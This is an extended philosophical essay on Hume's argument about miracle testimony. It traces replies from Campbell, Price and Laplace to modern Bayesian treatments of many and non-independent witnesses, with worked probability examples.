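Hume chooses miracle reports with unusually good witnesses, and he praises those witnesses. For example, the Roman historian Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian, in Alexandria, cured a blind man with his spittle and a lame man by touching him with his foot. Hume points out that Tacitus lived at the time and was not credulous, that Vespasian did not pretend to be a god, and that the witnesses were still telling the story after Vespasian's dynasty had fallen, when nobody would reward them for lying.

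The second case comes from the memoirs of Cardinal de Retz, a seventeenth-century French politician. In the cathedral at Saragossa in Spain, people showed him a doorkeeper with two legs. The whole town had seen the man with only one for seven years, and they said that he had recovered the other by rubbing holy oil on the stump. All the canons of the cathedral vouched for the story. Hume says that de Retz seems not to have believed it, and that he was right to think he could reject it without finding out how the deception worked. *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles*, a paper on this part of the essay, notes that de Retz never says he disbelieved the story. Hume inferred the disbelief from the cardinal's irreligious character.

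The principle that Hume attributes to de Retz is sound, and Broad gives a good example. In 1914 many people in Britain believed that 80,000 Russian soldiers had passed through England on their way to the war. Broad had heard that the rumour began when somebody read a telegram from Russia telling an English egg merchant that 80,000 Russians, meaning eggs, were coming. A future historian would hardly think of this explanation, and might well find it less plausible than the troops. When we know little about how a story began, our failure to think of an ordinary explanation is poor evidence that there is none.

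Broad applies this to the resurrection of Jesus. He thinks the direct testimony is feeble, but there is also indirect testimony that the disciples despaired after the crucifixion and then became confident that Jesus had risen. That change is not hard to believe, and a love of wonders would not have tempted witnesses to invent the despair. The resurrection would explain the change, but it remains the least probable explanation in itself, and we know so little about those days that there may be a simple alternative nobody will ever think of.

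Hume's third case was recent. People reported cures at the tomb of François de Pâris in the Paris cemetery of Saint-Médard. Pâris had been a Jansenist, a member of a strict Catholic movement that the Jesuits opposed. Hume says that respectable witnesses testified to many of the cures immediately, before honest judges, in one of the most educated cities in the world. When opponents tried to discredit one cure, 120 people swore to it. The head of the Paris police, who had nearly absolute powers and orders to suppress the miracles, seized and questioned witnesses but found nothing satisfactory against them.

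In another case the police chief sent a physician, Silva, to examine a woman named Thibault, who said that the tomb had cured her of swelling and paralysis. Silva concluded that she could not have been as ill as the witnesses claimed, since nobody could recover so completely so quickly. One sign, according to *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles*, was that her leg had not wasted as a paralysed leg would. The other side agreed that the recovery was impossible by natural means, but said that Silva had therefore given the best proof of the miracle. Hume says that Silva reasoned "like a man of sense".

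Hume sets only "the absolute impossibility or miraculous nature of the events" against all these witnesses, and he thinks this will satisfy all reasonable people. Some readers have found this outrageous. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace could hardly believe that the same man had also said that no miracle ever had good witnesses. The philosopher Richard Swinburne complained that Hume treats the number and honesty of the witnesses as irrelevant.

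*Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* defends Hume by considering who his readers were. In 1745 a rebel army backed by Catholic France had occupied Edinburgh for a month, and there were anti-Catholic riots across Britain, so Hume could rely on British Protestants to dismiss the Paris cures without argument. His praise of the witnesses to those cures then creates a problem for these readers. If we should believe in proportion to the evidence, and the evidence is better for the cures than for the miracles in the Bible, then anyone who rejects the cures should, other things being equal, reject the biblical miracles too. He praises the witnesses to the cure of Blaise Pascal's niece for the same reason. Her eye supposedly healed at the touch of a thorn from Christ's crown, and the Queen Regent of France, who disliked the Jansenists, sent her own physician, who came back convinced.

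This explains why Hume praises witnesses he doesn't believe, and it makes the passage a much better argument. But it is an argument from consistency, so it has no force against a Jansenist who believes both sets of miracles. A Protestant could also deny that other things are equal, perhaps by saying God had a purpose in raising Jesus and none in curing people at a tomb, which would appeal to Locke's exception again. Some of the examples are also weaker than others. David Johnson, a critic of Hume, points out that Vespasian's cures were not very impressive, and Tacitus may have accurately described something that was no miracle.

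### Eight days of darkness and the return of Queen Elizabeth

Near the end, Hume says that some miracles could be "of such a kind as to admit of proof from human testimony", although history may contain none. In his example, all authors, in all languages, agree that the whole earth was dark for eight days from the first of January 1600. The tradition is still strong everywhere, and every traveller comes home with the same account. Hume says that in that case philosophers should accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes.

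Hume imagines that all historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600. They also report that her physicians and the whole court saw her before and after her death, that Parliament proclaimed her successor, and that after a month in the grave she reappeared, took back the throne and governed for three more years. Hume says that he would be surprised, but would not have "the least inclination" to believe it. He would accept the public events and conclude that her death was faked. Someone might object that such a wise queen had nothing to gain from the trick and could hardly have deceived the world. He would still prefer that explanation, because knavery and folly are so common.

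Hume treats the cases differently because darkness resembles things we know about. He says there are many signs of decay in nature, so an event that seems to point towards nature's end is not wholly foreign to experience. We have no similar experience of the dead returning to life.

The testimony also differs between the two cases, though Hume says less about this. A few physicians and courtiers with a closed coffin could fake Elizabeth's death, and everyone else could honestly repeat what they had seen. But for a report of worldwide darkness to be false, people in China, Peru and Scotland who had never met would have to invent the same eight days, even though each could have checked by looking at the sky. By Hume's maxim, false testimony would be far more extraordinary in the case of the darkness, and I think this does more to justify his verdict than the remark about decay.

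The darkness may not be a good example of a miracle, however. If philosophers should look for its causes, they presumably expect to find natural ones, in which case it was a very strange event that broke no law. Broad shows that we can always explain a supposed miracle this way. Even if we accept that several dead men have risen, we can suppose that they shared some unknown quality that allows anyone who has it to return to life. Hume's two cases therefore show that testimony could establish an event contrary to all previous experience, but not that it could establish that God or a spirit had caused it.

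Millican changes the example to close this gap. In his version, the stars visibly move to spell out, in New Testament Greek, "I am the way and the truth and the life", and reports come by ship from every inhabited land, with no realistic chance of collusion. He thinks such testimony could convincingly establish a miracle, and that the religious message would make a supernatural cause more credible. Hume thought that a religious purpose always made a story more suspicious. He was right about cases where a few believers could have made the story up, but his point has much less force when the witnesses are strangers all over the world.

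### What Hume claims

Broad and others read Hume as saying that no testimony could ever establish a miracle, since uniform experience counts against it and witnesses are sometimes wrong. Some passages support this reading. Hume speaks of "absolute impossibility" in the Paris cases, and says that Elizabeth's death "neither was, nor possibly could be real". Earman goes further and reads Hume's theory of induction as giving miracles a probability of zero.

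But Hume's maxim gives the condition under which testimony is enough, and he would have no use for it if he thought testimony could never be enough. He writes that if the falsehood of the report would be more miraculous than the event, "then, and not till then", the report can command his belief. He also describes the case of the darkness to show that his conclusion has limits. The philosopher Antony Flew therefore took him to claim only that the standard is very high, and *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* agrees. This reading also fits the first sentence of Part II, which would be pointless if Part I had already shown that no testimony could be enough.

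Broad argues that the stricter reading would also make Hume's rule a bad one for science. If one report of an exception to a supposed law should not affect my belief, then neither should a second report, or any number of reports. The people who discover exceptions are seldom the people who explain them, so theorists would dismiss the reports instead of trying to explain the exceptions. Broad believes that a milder reading leads to the same result, because a second report changes neither my own experience nor my general knowledge that witnesses can be wrong. But Hume lists the number of witnesses among the things that affect the strength of testimony, so on his account several reports can be stronger evidence than one.

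For religious miracles, Hume does lay down a general rule that no human testimony can prove a miracle so as to make it "a just foundation" for a system of religion. He asks the reader to notice this limitation. If someone attributed Elizabeth's return to a new religion, he says, that alone would be full proof of a cheat, and sensible people should reject the story "without farther examination". He reasons that people have told more falsehoods about religious miracles than about anything else.

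Hume claims that no testimony has in fact been good enough to establish a miracle, and that none can be good enough to found a religion. His argument for the first claim is much better. The bad record of religious reports is a good reason to trust the next one less, and Hume writes that it must "diminish very much" the authority of such testimony. It does not follow that one should never listen to such reports, because someone who refuses to examine further cases will never find out whether one of them is different.

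Broad's view is close to Hume's more modest claim. He thinks that evidence could in principle prove a miracle, but that none has yet done so. Hume ends more mockingly, saying that Christianity "cannot be believed by any reasonable person without" a miracle in the believer's own mind that overturns all the principles of his understanding.

### Does "uniform experience" beg the question?

When Hume says that nobody has ever observed a dead man come to life "in any age or country", he assumes that the witnesses in the Gospels were wrong, which is what his argument is supposed to show. George Campbell made a version of this objection in 1762. He pointed out that most of our knowledge of other ages comes from testimony, and that Hume himself admits that histories are full of miracles.

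Hume can repair this by leaving out the disputed cases. Earman's presumptive law requires only that people have examined many cases and found no exceptions among them. Nobody disputes that an enormous number of people have died and stayed dead. As Broad observes, this is still testimony against testimony, since few of us have witnessed many deaths, but there is a vast amount of testimony that the dead stay dead and very little that anyone has come back to life.

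The repaired premise is true, but Millican argues that it does not help much, because Christians accept it. They agree that the dead stay dead when nature takes its course; otherwise the resurrection of Jesus would not be special. They disagree with Hume about whether God once made an exception. It again looks like begging the question to infer what happens when God intervenes from what happens when he does not.

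Hume gives the same answer to this as he gives to Locke. Even if God is almighty, we can learn how he acts only from experience of his works, "in the usual course of nature". We must therefore still compare how often people tell falsehoods with how often laws fail. Millican finds this too quick, because miracles are by definition departures from the usual course, and an event that no law predicts can still be evidence of a purpose, as the message in the stars would be.

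Millican thinks Hume should instead have relied on another point in his essay, the poor record of miracle reports. People have reported huge numbers of miracles in support of many incompatible religions, and none that could be critically examined has clearly survived. Unlike the record of ordinary deaths, this record bears directly on whether supernatural agents intervene. Using it also avoids the circularity, provided we count only the cases people could check and do not assume the others were false. A believer who has independent reasons to expect God to act may still start from a higher credence than Hume did. But someone without such reasons should treat a new report much like any other story of a kind that has repeatedly failed when people looked into it.

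### Does Hume's doubt about induction undercut him?

Broad thought that Hume's doubts about induction, the step from past cases to future ones, left him unable to criticise people who believe in miracles. Hume rejects a miracle because long experience has given him a habit of expecting nature to be regular. A religious enthusiast accepts it because he loves wonders and wants his religion to be true. We know the psychological cause of each belief, and by Hume's own account neither has a logical justification. Broad concluded that Hume is therefore not entitled to say that a wise man *ought* to proportion his belief to the evidence.

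Broad also suggests a reply Hume could make. Beliefs that come from regular experience have mostly turned out true, while those that come from prejudice or love of the wonderful have often turned out false. Someone who cannot justify induction can still notice this difference. Broad thinks this position is consistent, but that it should make us slow to accept an exception to a well-established law rather than certain that there are none.

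Like Hume's own defence of custom, this reply cannot convince someone who doubts experience altogether. But the believer in miracles relies on experience. He wants us to accept an event because witnesses reported it, and in Hume's view "It is experience only, which gives authority to human testimony". If we had no reason to expect the future or the unobserved past to resemble what we have observed, we would have no reason to think these witnesses were as honest as others have been. Doubts about induction would then count against the report as well as against the law of nature. To avoid this, the believer would have to show that we are entitled to trust people's reports before we have any experience of whether they tell the truth.

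## The first replies, from Campbell to Whately, 1762 to 1819

In *A Dissertation on Miracles* (1762), the Scottish clergyman George Campbell argued that people are entitled to trust one another's reports before they have any experience of whether those reports are true. Earman reprints long extracts from the book. Campbell reasoned that if trust in testimony came only from experience, children would start out suspicious and become credulous with age. But children begin by believing whatever people tell them, and experience teaches them to believe less.

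Campbell also compares testimony with memory. Experience sometimes shows that a memory is wrong, but nobody could learn from experience without first trusting memory. So experience can correct a source of belief without giving it all its authority. Campbell concludes that we should presume a witness is telling the truth until we find a reason for doubt. On Hume's view, only experience can justify this presumption.

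Thomas Reid, another philosopher from Aberdeen, developed the idea in his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764; the passage also appears in *The Philosophy of Reid*). He thought God had given people two instincts that fit together. The first is a tendency to tell the truth. Reid says even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, and he compares lying to taking medicine, which nobody does without a further purpose. The second is a tendency to believe what others say, which he calls the "principle of credulity". Reid argues that nobody could learn a language without it. A child has to assume that people will go on using a word for the same thing, and a promise to do so would not help, because the child would have to trust the words of the promise.

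This is a good account of how trust begins, but Hume could accept much of it. He agreed that people are naturally credulous, and complained about it. Reid's better reply is that most people could not find their own reasons for a thousandth of what others tell them, so anyone who waited for such reasons would learn almost nothing. But Reid also says that experience limits our credulity. The presumption in a witness's favour is therefore a starting point, and does not settle how much we should doubt a witness who reports something very strange.

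### Campbell's ferry

Campbell answers with the example of a ferry. He has lived near it for years and knows that it has safely crossed the river a thousand times each way. A stranger tells him in earnest that he has just watched from the bank as the boat sank with its passengers. Campbell says that anyone with common sense would count this as probable evidence that the boat was lost. But Hume tells us to subtract the smaller number of cases from the larger, and subtracting one reported loss from two thousand safe crossings would leave 1,999 degrees of evidence that the stranger is wrong.

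Campbell thinks Hume weighs the wrong evidence against the stranger's report. The boat's past crossings and its sinking today are different facts, and one can believe all of them. A second man coming from the river who said that the boat had landed safely would really contradict the stranger, and in Campbell's view his word would count for more than fifty thousand earlier crossings. We could also dismiss the story if people who knew the stranger said that he was a notorious liar who enjoyed alarming people.

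Probability theory supports Campbell's verdict, though not all of his reasons. Suppose that the boat sinks once in 2,000 crossings, and that one person in ten who had seen it sink would tell Campbell, while only one in a million would invent the story. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000, and the odds are about 50 to 1 that the boat has sunk. These figures are made up, but hardly anyone does tell this particular lie. If the speaker is instead the notorious liar, who tells the story to one stranger in a hundred when nothing has happened, the ratio falls to 10 and the chance that the boat has sunk is about 1 in 200. The safe crossings matter a great deal here, so Campbell is wrong to say that, once witnesses have spoken, earlier experience is generally "like the dust of the balance".

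Hume could object that boats do sink, while the dead do not rise. Campbell answers with Hume's own story of eight days of darkness. Nothing is more regular than day and night, yet Hume says that enough testimony should make us certain of the darkness. Campbell asks how testimony can do this if it gets all its force from experience, and experience is entirely against the darkness. One answer is that so many false reports would be unlikely, but Campbell says that a delirium affecting all mankind would be no greater a miracle than the darkness, and that Hume gives no rule for measuring miracles. He adds that if "miraculous" only means "improbable", Hume's maxim is true but uninformative.

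He joked that Hume should invent a rule for converting different kinds of evidence into one unit, as arithmetic converts pounds into pence. Without such a rule, subtracting the number of witnesses from the number of crossings is like thinking that eleven pence is more than seven pounds because eleven is more than seven. The likelihood ratio is a rule of this kind, although a hearer often has to guess the numbers that go into it.

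Campbell and Hume exchanged views on the manuscript through a mutual friend. According to the Library of Historical Apologetics, a website devoted to defences of Christianity, Hume told another friend that "the Scotch theologue" had beaten him. If he did say this, he still did not withdraw the argument. Earman thinks a different critic, Richard Price, worried Hume more.

### Price's newspaper and the lottery

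Price was a Welsh mathematician and a Protestant minister outside the Church of England. He replied to Hume in the last of his *Four Dissertations* (1767). He imagines a newspaper that is right two times out of three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a man reaching his hundredth year or a woman having triplets. Each event is rarer than a false report in this newspaper. If we reject every report of an event that is rarer than a false report, we reject all nine, although six should be true.

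Price is right about this newspaper, but only because he assumes that it is right two times out of three about such stories. That figure is already the probability that such a story is true, given that the paper has printed it. Hume and his opponents disagree about this probability in the case of a miracle.

Price's lottery is a better example because it starts from the event's improbability before anyone reported it. The odds against any particular winning number are enormous, and newspapers make mistakes much more often than a given number wins. Yet we believe the result when we read it. Campbell had made a similar point about comets. If someone mentions at random that a comet will appear at a certain hour in a certain part of the sky, we can be almost sure it won't, but we believe an honest astronomer who says that one did. Price concluded that improbability alone does not weaken a report.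 He thought that if a witness is right nine times out of ten, the odds are nine to one in favour of whatever the witness says, as long as there is no motive to deceive.

Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a clerk prints the correct number 99% of the time. Over 100,000 draws, number 79 should win 100 times, and the clerk prints it correctly in 99 of those. Other numbers win the remaining 99,900 draws, and the clerk makes 999 mistakes. If the mistakes fall evenly on the 999 wrong numbers available each time, 79 appears by mistake once. So 99 of the 100 reports that 79 won are correct, and such a report is 99% credible, as Price said, even though 79 had only one chance in a thousand of winning.

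Now suppose that every mistake is a report of 79, perhaps because the clerk has a bet on it. There are then 999 false reports of 79 and 99 true ones, so someone who reads that 79 has won should have a credence of only 99 in 1,098, or about 9%, that it did. The clerk is as accurate as before and the number is as improbable as before. Only the chance of this particular false report has changed, rising from one in 99,900 to one in a hundred.

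The prior odds are 1 to 999 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is 98,901 in the first case, because a clerk whose errors are spread out will hardly ever print 79 by mistake, and 99 in the second. The test for a rare disease resembles the second case.

Price overlooked this in one of his own examples. Someone takes a ball in the dark from a heap of white and black ones, and a witness who sees colours correctly nine times out of ten says that it is black. Price thought that the chance of a black ball was 90% whatever the heap contained. For the three heaps he describes, Bayes' rule gives:

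| White balls | Black balls | Chance that the ball is black |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 33 | 82% |
| 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 99 | 1 | 8% |

Price reasoned correctly that a witness sees no worse when black balls are rare. But there are then many more white balls to misjudge, and a witness who misjudges one can only call it black. Earman makes this criticism of Price, and it shows that even an honest witness becomes less credible when every mistake about a common event produces a report of the same rare one.

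Price did understand how motives could have this effect. He says we would readily believe a report that number 1500 came first in a lottery but hesitate over number 1, although it was just as likely to win, because people enjoy telling a surprising story and a liar would be more likely to choose number 1. He also imagines a man who says he walked through Guildhall during a lottery and heard his own age, the day of the month and the year drawn together. We would hardly believe him. But if he only told us the numbers, and we noticed the coincidence ourselves, we would have no special reason for doubt.

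Price then applied this to the Gospels. If we have no more reason to doubt the apostles when they say that Jesus rose than when they say that Pilate had him crucified, we should believe both. Price thought this was nearly the case, and pointed out that they describe ordinary and miraculous events in the same plain style. But a resurrection is much more like number 1 than number 1500, because grieving followers have reasons to hope for it and people who love wonders have reasons to repeat it. Price showed that Hume could not dismiss a report merely because the event was improbable, but he did not show that a false report of a particular miracle is as unlikely as a false report of a particular lottery number.

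Until 1768, Hume's essay said that no testimony for a miracle "can ever possibly amount to a Probability". In that year's edition, Hume changed this to say that none "has ever amounted to" one. The timing suggests Price's influence, but Earman thinks this is unclear because even the first edition had a footnote admitting that testimony might prove some miracles.

### Laplace on extraordinary events

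The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out both versions of the lottery in his *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), with a witness who lies one time in ten. If the witness has no favourite number when he lies, his report that 79 was drawn from an urn of 1,000 numbers has a 90% chance of being true. If he has a stake in 79 and names it in one lie out of nine, the chance is 7.5%. Laplace then considers an urn with 999 black balls and one white. A witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white, so a report of a white ball is true less than 1% of the time. With a million balls, it is true about nine times in a million.

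Laplace concluded that the more extraordinary an event is, the more likely it is that the witness is wrong. His own example of the numbered urn is a counterexample if "extraordinary" only means improbable. The conclusion holds for events that stand out from all the other possible outcomes, as drawing the white ball does, which is what people usually mean by "extraordinary".

He also discusses an argument that divides a miracle into ordinary parts. One witness says he saw a man dead a fortnight ago, and another says he saw the same man alive yesterday. Neither report is strange on its own, so perhaps we should believe both. Laplace replies with an example of two urns, one holding a million white balls and the other a million black. Someone moves a ball from one urn to the other, then draws a ball from the second urn. Each draw has its own witness, who is right nine times out of ten, and each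 says the ball was white. Both can be right only if a white ball was put in among the million black ones and then drawn out again. Laplace calculates the chance of this at about 1 in 220,000, so one of the witnesses is almost certainly wrong, though we cannot tell which. In the same way, one of the two people who reported seeing the man may have mistaken him for someone else.

Laplace used a similar calculation to answer Blaise Pascal's argument that it is worth obeying God for even a small chance of infinite happiness. If people who make up such promises tend to promise the largest reward, then the larger the promise, the less credible it is. Laplace argued that an infinite reward would therefore have an infinitely small probability, and the advantage would disappear. His argument assumes that the possible rewards are like numbered tickets, each equally likely to be drawn, which a religious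 believer need not accept.

Laplace also thought that reports weaken as they pass from person to person. If each person in a chain is right nine times out of ten, and the event was as improbable as drawing one particular number from a vast urn, the story has about a 35% chance of being true after ten people and 12% after twenty. Hume had explained why people don't feel this loss of probability. The mathematician John Craig had calculated that the evidence for Christianity would run out 1,454 years after he wrote, but Laplace thought Craig's analysis was faulty.

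Laplace thought we could sometimes accept an extraordinary event. If a man told us that he had thrown a hundred dice and they had all landed on the same face, we would not believe him. If we saw it ourselves, we would accept it after checking the circumstances carefully and asking other people to look. But he thought only an "immense weight of testimonies" could justify believing that the laws of nature had been suspended.

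### Did Bayes write to answer Hume?

Price should have been well placed to do these calculations, because he had published the paper that made Thomas Bayes famous. He found it among the manuscripts of Bayes, a fellow Nonconformist minister, who died in 1761. The paper shows how to infer the probability of an event from how many times it has happened and failed to happen. Price used the result to argue against Hume that even a die that has landed on the same face a million times may have other faces.

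In *The True Title of Bayes's Essay* (2013), Stigler argues that Price intended from the beginning to use the paper against Hume. The Royal Society printed it under a dull title about "a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances". But on the separate copies that Price ordered in 1764, the title describes a method of calculating "the Exact Probability of All Conclusions founded on Induction". The paper did not achieve that much, but the title suited a reply to Hume well, and Price used the same words in a footnote to his 1767 dissertation.

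Stigler thinks Bayes may have had the same purpose. Hume's essay appeared in 1748, and Bayes's earliest surviving notes on the problem date from 1749 or earlier. Bayes and Price, both ministers, were friends, and Bayes left Price £100 in his will. The paper does not mention Hume, however, and Stigler admits that Bayes's motive is the most speculative part of his account.

Diniz and Bellhouse (2022), in *Mr. Bayes and the classics*, use the dates to argue against the idea that Hume prompted Bayes's work. In a book of 1749, the physician David Hartley described a solution to the problem Bayes worked on, by an unnamed "ingenious Friend" who they think was Bayes. Hume's book went on sale in about April 1748, and Hartley's went to the printer in early December. If the friend was Bayes, he had at most eight months to read Hume, solve a hard mathematical problem and tell Hartley. They think he was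 more likely studying Abraham De Moivre's *The Doctrine of Chances* (1738), since his letters discuss problems from the same part of that book.

Diniz and Bellhouse's argument from dates depends on Bayes being the friend, which nobody has proved. They also acknowledge that Hume had published his doubts about induction in 1739, so Bayes could have started a reply before the essay on miracles came out. They have evidence that Bayes was reading De Moivre, but there is no direct evidence that he was answering Hume, and Price's purpose is much better documented than his.

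### Stones from the sky

Price warned that people who reasoned like Hume would reject true reports about nature. He said that if you told an ordinary man you could bottle lightning and discharge it through your friends, the man would think you were mad or lying. Many eighteenth-century scholars took a similar view of stories about stones falling from the sky.

Ybarra's *L'Aigle Meteorite Fall of 1803* (2018) gives their reasons. Most reports were second-hand and came from the countryside, and the idea seemed physically impossible. Many people also believed that certain stones fell with lightning and had supernatural powers, a belief naturalists had worked hard to refute. Some scholars thought the stones came from volcanoes, while others, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, thought lightning might have formed them.

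In 1794 the physicist Ernst Chladni argued that masses of iron found on the ground had come from space. He pointed out that people often reported a fireball and a fall of stones together, and that the stones resembled one another. Some scientists agreed and others rejected the idea completely. One weakness of his work, according to Smithsonian Magazine, was that he had not visited a fall site or interviewed witnesses. Astronomers then found the first two asteroids, Ceres in 1801 and Pallas in 1802, which made it easier to believe that small bodies existed in space. Also in 1802, chemists showed that the fallen stones contained different minerals from rocks on Earth.

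On 26 April 1803 thousands of stones fell around L'Aigle, a town in Normandy. The French government sent the young physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot to investigate. He interviewed travellers, coachmen, clergymen and professional people, according to Cambridge University Press' *Jean-Baptiste Biot, founder of the scientific study of meteorites* (2021), and Ybarra says Biot considered their credibility and possible biases. He also compared the stones with the local rock and, according to Linda Hall Library's *Jean-Baptiste Biot*, searched the area, including its factories, for anything that resembled them, but found nothing.

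Biot's report convinced most scholars. In *Cosmos*, his survey of the physical world, Alexander von Humboldt later wrote that Biot had investigated this fall more carefully than anyone had investigated the others. The Linda Hall Library says that hardly anyone accepted that meteorites came from space before L'Aigle, and nearly everyone did afterwards. In Ybarra's account the change was less dramatic, because the asteroids and the chemical analyses had already won Chladni some support.

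The witnesses were believed because Biot made the ordinary explanations implausible. One villager could have picked up an odd stone after a thunderstorm and misunderstood it, but people of many trades were much less likely to make the same mistake on the same afternoon, with thousands of stones unlike any others in the district lying there to support them. Testimony was not the only reason, since by 1803 the event was less improbable than it had seemed twenty years earlier. Like the frost that Hume's Indian prince doubted, falling stones broke no law of nature, so accepting them is consistent with Hume's maxim. The scholars' earlier doubts may also have been reasonable, except when they refused to look into the reports.

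### Whately's doubts about Napoleon

In 1819 the Oxford clergyman Richard Whately, later Archbishop of Dublin, published an anonymous satire called *Historic Doubts Relative to Napoleon Buonaparte*. Napoleon was then alive and a prisoner on St Helena. Whately pretends to doubt that Napoleon ever existed, and applies to him the tests Hume had applied to miracles.

Whately points out that most people in Britain knew of Napoleon only from newspapers. The editors had seldom seen the events themselves, copied from one another, and made money from amazing stories. Their accounts often contradicted each other. Some people said they had seen Napoleon on board a ship at Plymouth, but they had only seen a man in a cocked hat and been told who he was. The story was also incredible in itself. A man conquered most of Europe, lost an enormous army in Russia, raised another, lost his throne, and came back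 from exile with a handful of followers to take France again. The story flattered the English, who had never given in to him, and helped their government justify high taxes. Whately suggests that a consistent follower of Hume should at least suspend judgement.

The joke works against anyone who thinks a list of suspicious features is enough to discredit a report. Interested witnesses, contradictions and amazing events occur throughout history, and if they always justified disbelief, we would have to reject most of it. The joke also works against Hume's more extreme remarks, such as his advice to reject some stories without further examination.

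Whately's *Historic Doubts Relative to Napoleon Buonaparte* does less damage to Hume's maxim. Napoleon's career was astonishing, but armies do win battles and exiles do return, so nothing in it was a miracle in Hume's sense. If the story were false, French and British editors, on opposite sides of the war, would have had to invent the same emperor. Hundreds of thousands of soldiers would have had to go along with it, and so would the kings who said he had driven them from their thrones. By Hume's own test, such a deception would be far harder to believe than Napoleon's career.

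## Many witnesses, from Babbage in the 1830s to the present

Few people could doubt Napoleon's career, because too many others would have had to make up the same story. In the 1830s the English mathematician Charles Babbage, the designer of early calculating machines, turned this into a general argument against Hume. He claimed that if independent witnesses "speak truth more frequently than falsehood", there is always some number of them whose agreement on a falsehood would be more improbable than the miracle. Earman revived the argument in modern notation in *Bayes, Hume, and Miracles* (1993).

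Let p be the probability that a witness reports the miracle if it happened, and q the probability that the same witness reports it if it did not. Assume that p and q are the same for everyone. If the witnesses are independent, the probability that two of them report a real miracle is p × p, and the probability that two of them report one that never happened is q × q. For n witnesses the probabilities are pⁿ and qⁿ, so the likelihood ratio is (p/q)ⁿ and Bayes' rule becomes:

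**posterior odds = prior odds × (p/q)ⁿ**

Each new witness multiplies the odds by p/q, so as long as p is larger than q, enough witnesses will overcome any prior above zero. Suppose the prior is one in a hundred million and p is ten times q. One witness raises the odds to 1 in ten million. Eight witnesses give about even odds, and nine give about 10 to 1 in favour of the miracle.

The witnesses need not be very reliable. Some people might be so fond of wonders that they would report a miracle six times in ten when one had happened and three times in ten when none had. Nobody would trust one of them alone, but p/q is 2, so 27 of them in agreement would make the same event more likely than not.

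Earman uses the prior of one in a hundred million to state Hume's case in its most plausible form. The chance that a religious believer would deceive or be deceived is surely much higher, so one believer's word is not enough. Babbage's formula shows that this reasoning does not automatically apply to many witnesses. Earman doubts that any actual testimony has made a religious miracle probable, but he denies that Hume could rule this out in advance.

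### Witnesses who make the same mistake

The formula depends on the witnesses being independent, which is hard to establish. People who talk to one another may change their stories to match, and a few contrary people may change theirs to differ. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Hume, Miracles and the Many Witnesses Objection* (2018) points out that when Paul says five hundred people saw the risen Jesus, we have one man's report about five hundred witnesses. The Gospels are not four separate reports either, since the later writers drew on the earlier ones. Millican complains that Earman mostly ignores how anyone could know that witnesses were independent.

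In *Hume and the Independent Witnesses*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed (2015) argues that even witnesses who have had no contact lack the kind of independence that Babbage needs. His example reverses Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch a ring of cells. In Ahmed's version, people in sealed cells all watch one stage, where a self-proclaimed prophet has promised a miracle. Each is honest, sensible and sceptical, and none has ever communicated with another. Each writes a report before leaving, and all the reports say that a man walked unsupported across a tank of water.

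Suppose you are the man on the stage and know that what you did was a trick. If the first report shows that a careful observer was fooled, you have reason to think the trick was a good one, so you expect the second report to be wrong too. The first false report has made another more probable, although the two witnesses never met. Babbage's formula does not allow for this. It multiplies by q for every witness, as if the tenth were as unlikely to be fooled as the first, even after nine others have been.

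Suppose you don't know whether it was a trick. As you read more matching reports, you can soon dismiss the idea that each witness made a separate mistake. But you would expect matching reports from either a real miracle or an excellent illusion, so they give you no reason to favour one over the other. If the illusion was more probable than the miracle at the start, it remains more probable after a thousand reports.

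A small chance of a shared cause is enough to change the result completely. Suppose the prior is still one in a hundred million, and each witness always reports a miracle when one occurs and reports one a tenth of the time when none does. Suppose also that, if there was no miracle, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that some shared cause made every witness report one.

| Witnesses, all agreeing | Odds if they make mistakes only separately | Odds with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared cause |
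|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 million | 1 to 10 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10,000 | 1 to 20,000 |
| 8 | even | just below 1 to 10,000 |
| 9 | 10 to 1 | just below 1 to 10,000 |
| 100 | 10⁹² to 1 | just below 1 to 10,000 |

The odds of the miracle stay below 1 to 10,000 however many witnesses report it. If there was no miracle, the chance of unanimous reports is still at least 1 in 10,000, because the shared cause alone produces them that often, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 10,000. The witnesses do make the miracle thousands of times more probable, but nearly all of that increase comes from the first eight witnesses. To make the miracle more likely than not, we would need to know that the shared cause was even rarer than the miracle.

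Ahmed's conclusion depends on what one believes before hearing the witnesses. Someone who starts out thinking a miracle more likely than a good trick will end up believing in the miracle. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains, Ahmed thinks that even religious people should usually start out mildly sceptical of a particular report, since they reject most of the miracles that other religions claim.

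The argument also applies only when all the evidence is of the same kind. If some witnesses had helped to build the stage, and others had watched from underneath the tank, their reports would rule out many tricks that could fool people in the cells. Likewise, a suspect may have left DNA at a crime scene for an innocent reason. Sending the sample to ten more laboratories will not test that explanation, but finding the murder weapon in the suspect's house might. Different kinds of evidence help because a single cause is less likely to have produced all of them.

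For this reason, Ahmed's argument does not show that testimony could never establish a miracle. It has little force against worldwide reports like those in Hume's story of eight days of darkness, or against testimony backed by physical evidence, as at L'Aigle. But when a thousand people in one place watch the same thing in the same state of mind, their testimony may add little to that of the first ten.

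### When agreement is suspicious

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that more agreement should sometimes make us less confident, once we allow for a systemic failure, meaning a fault that affects all the evidence at once. They apply the idea to archaeological finds, evidence in court and the tests that cryptographers use to check whether a number is prime.

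An invented police line-up shows how the effect arises. Suppose the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and each witness picks out a guilty suspect half the time and an innocent one a tenth of the time. Suppose also that one line-up in a hundred is so badly arranged that every witness picks the suspect, guilty or not. One identification makes guilt 82% probable, and two make it 93%. If further witnesses all agree, the probability falls to 88% after four identifications and 52% after ten.

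This happens because eyewitnesses are unreliable. If the line-up was fair and the suspect guilty, all ten witnesses would pick the suspect only about once in a thousand times. One line-up in a hundred is biased, and in a biased line-up all ten always pick the suspect. A unanimous result therefore probably comes from a biased line-up, which provides no evidence about guilt. If bias were impossible, the same ten witnesses would make the odds of guilt nearly ten million to one. The same reasoning applies to an experiment in which one fault affects every reading.

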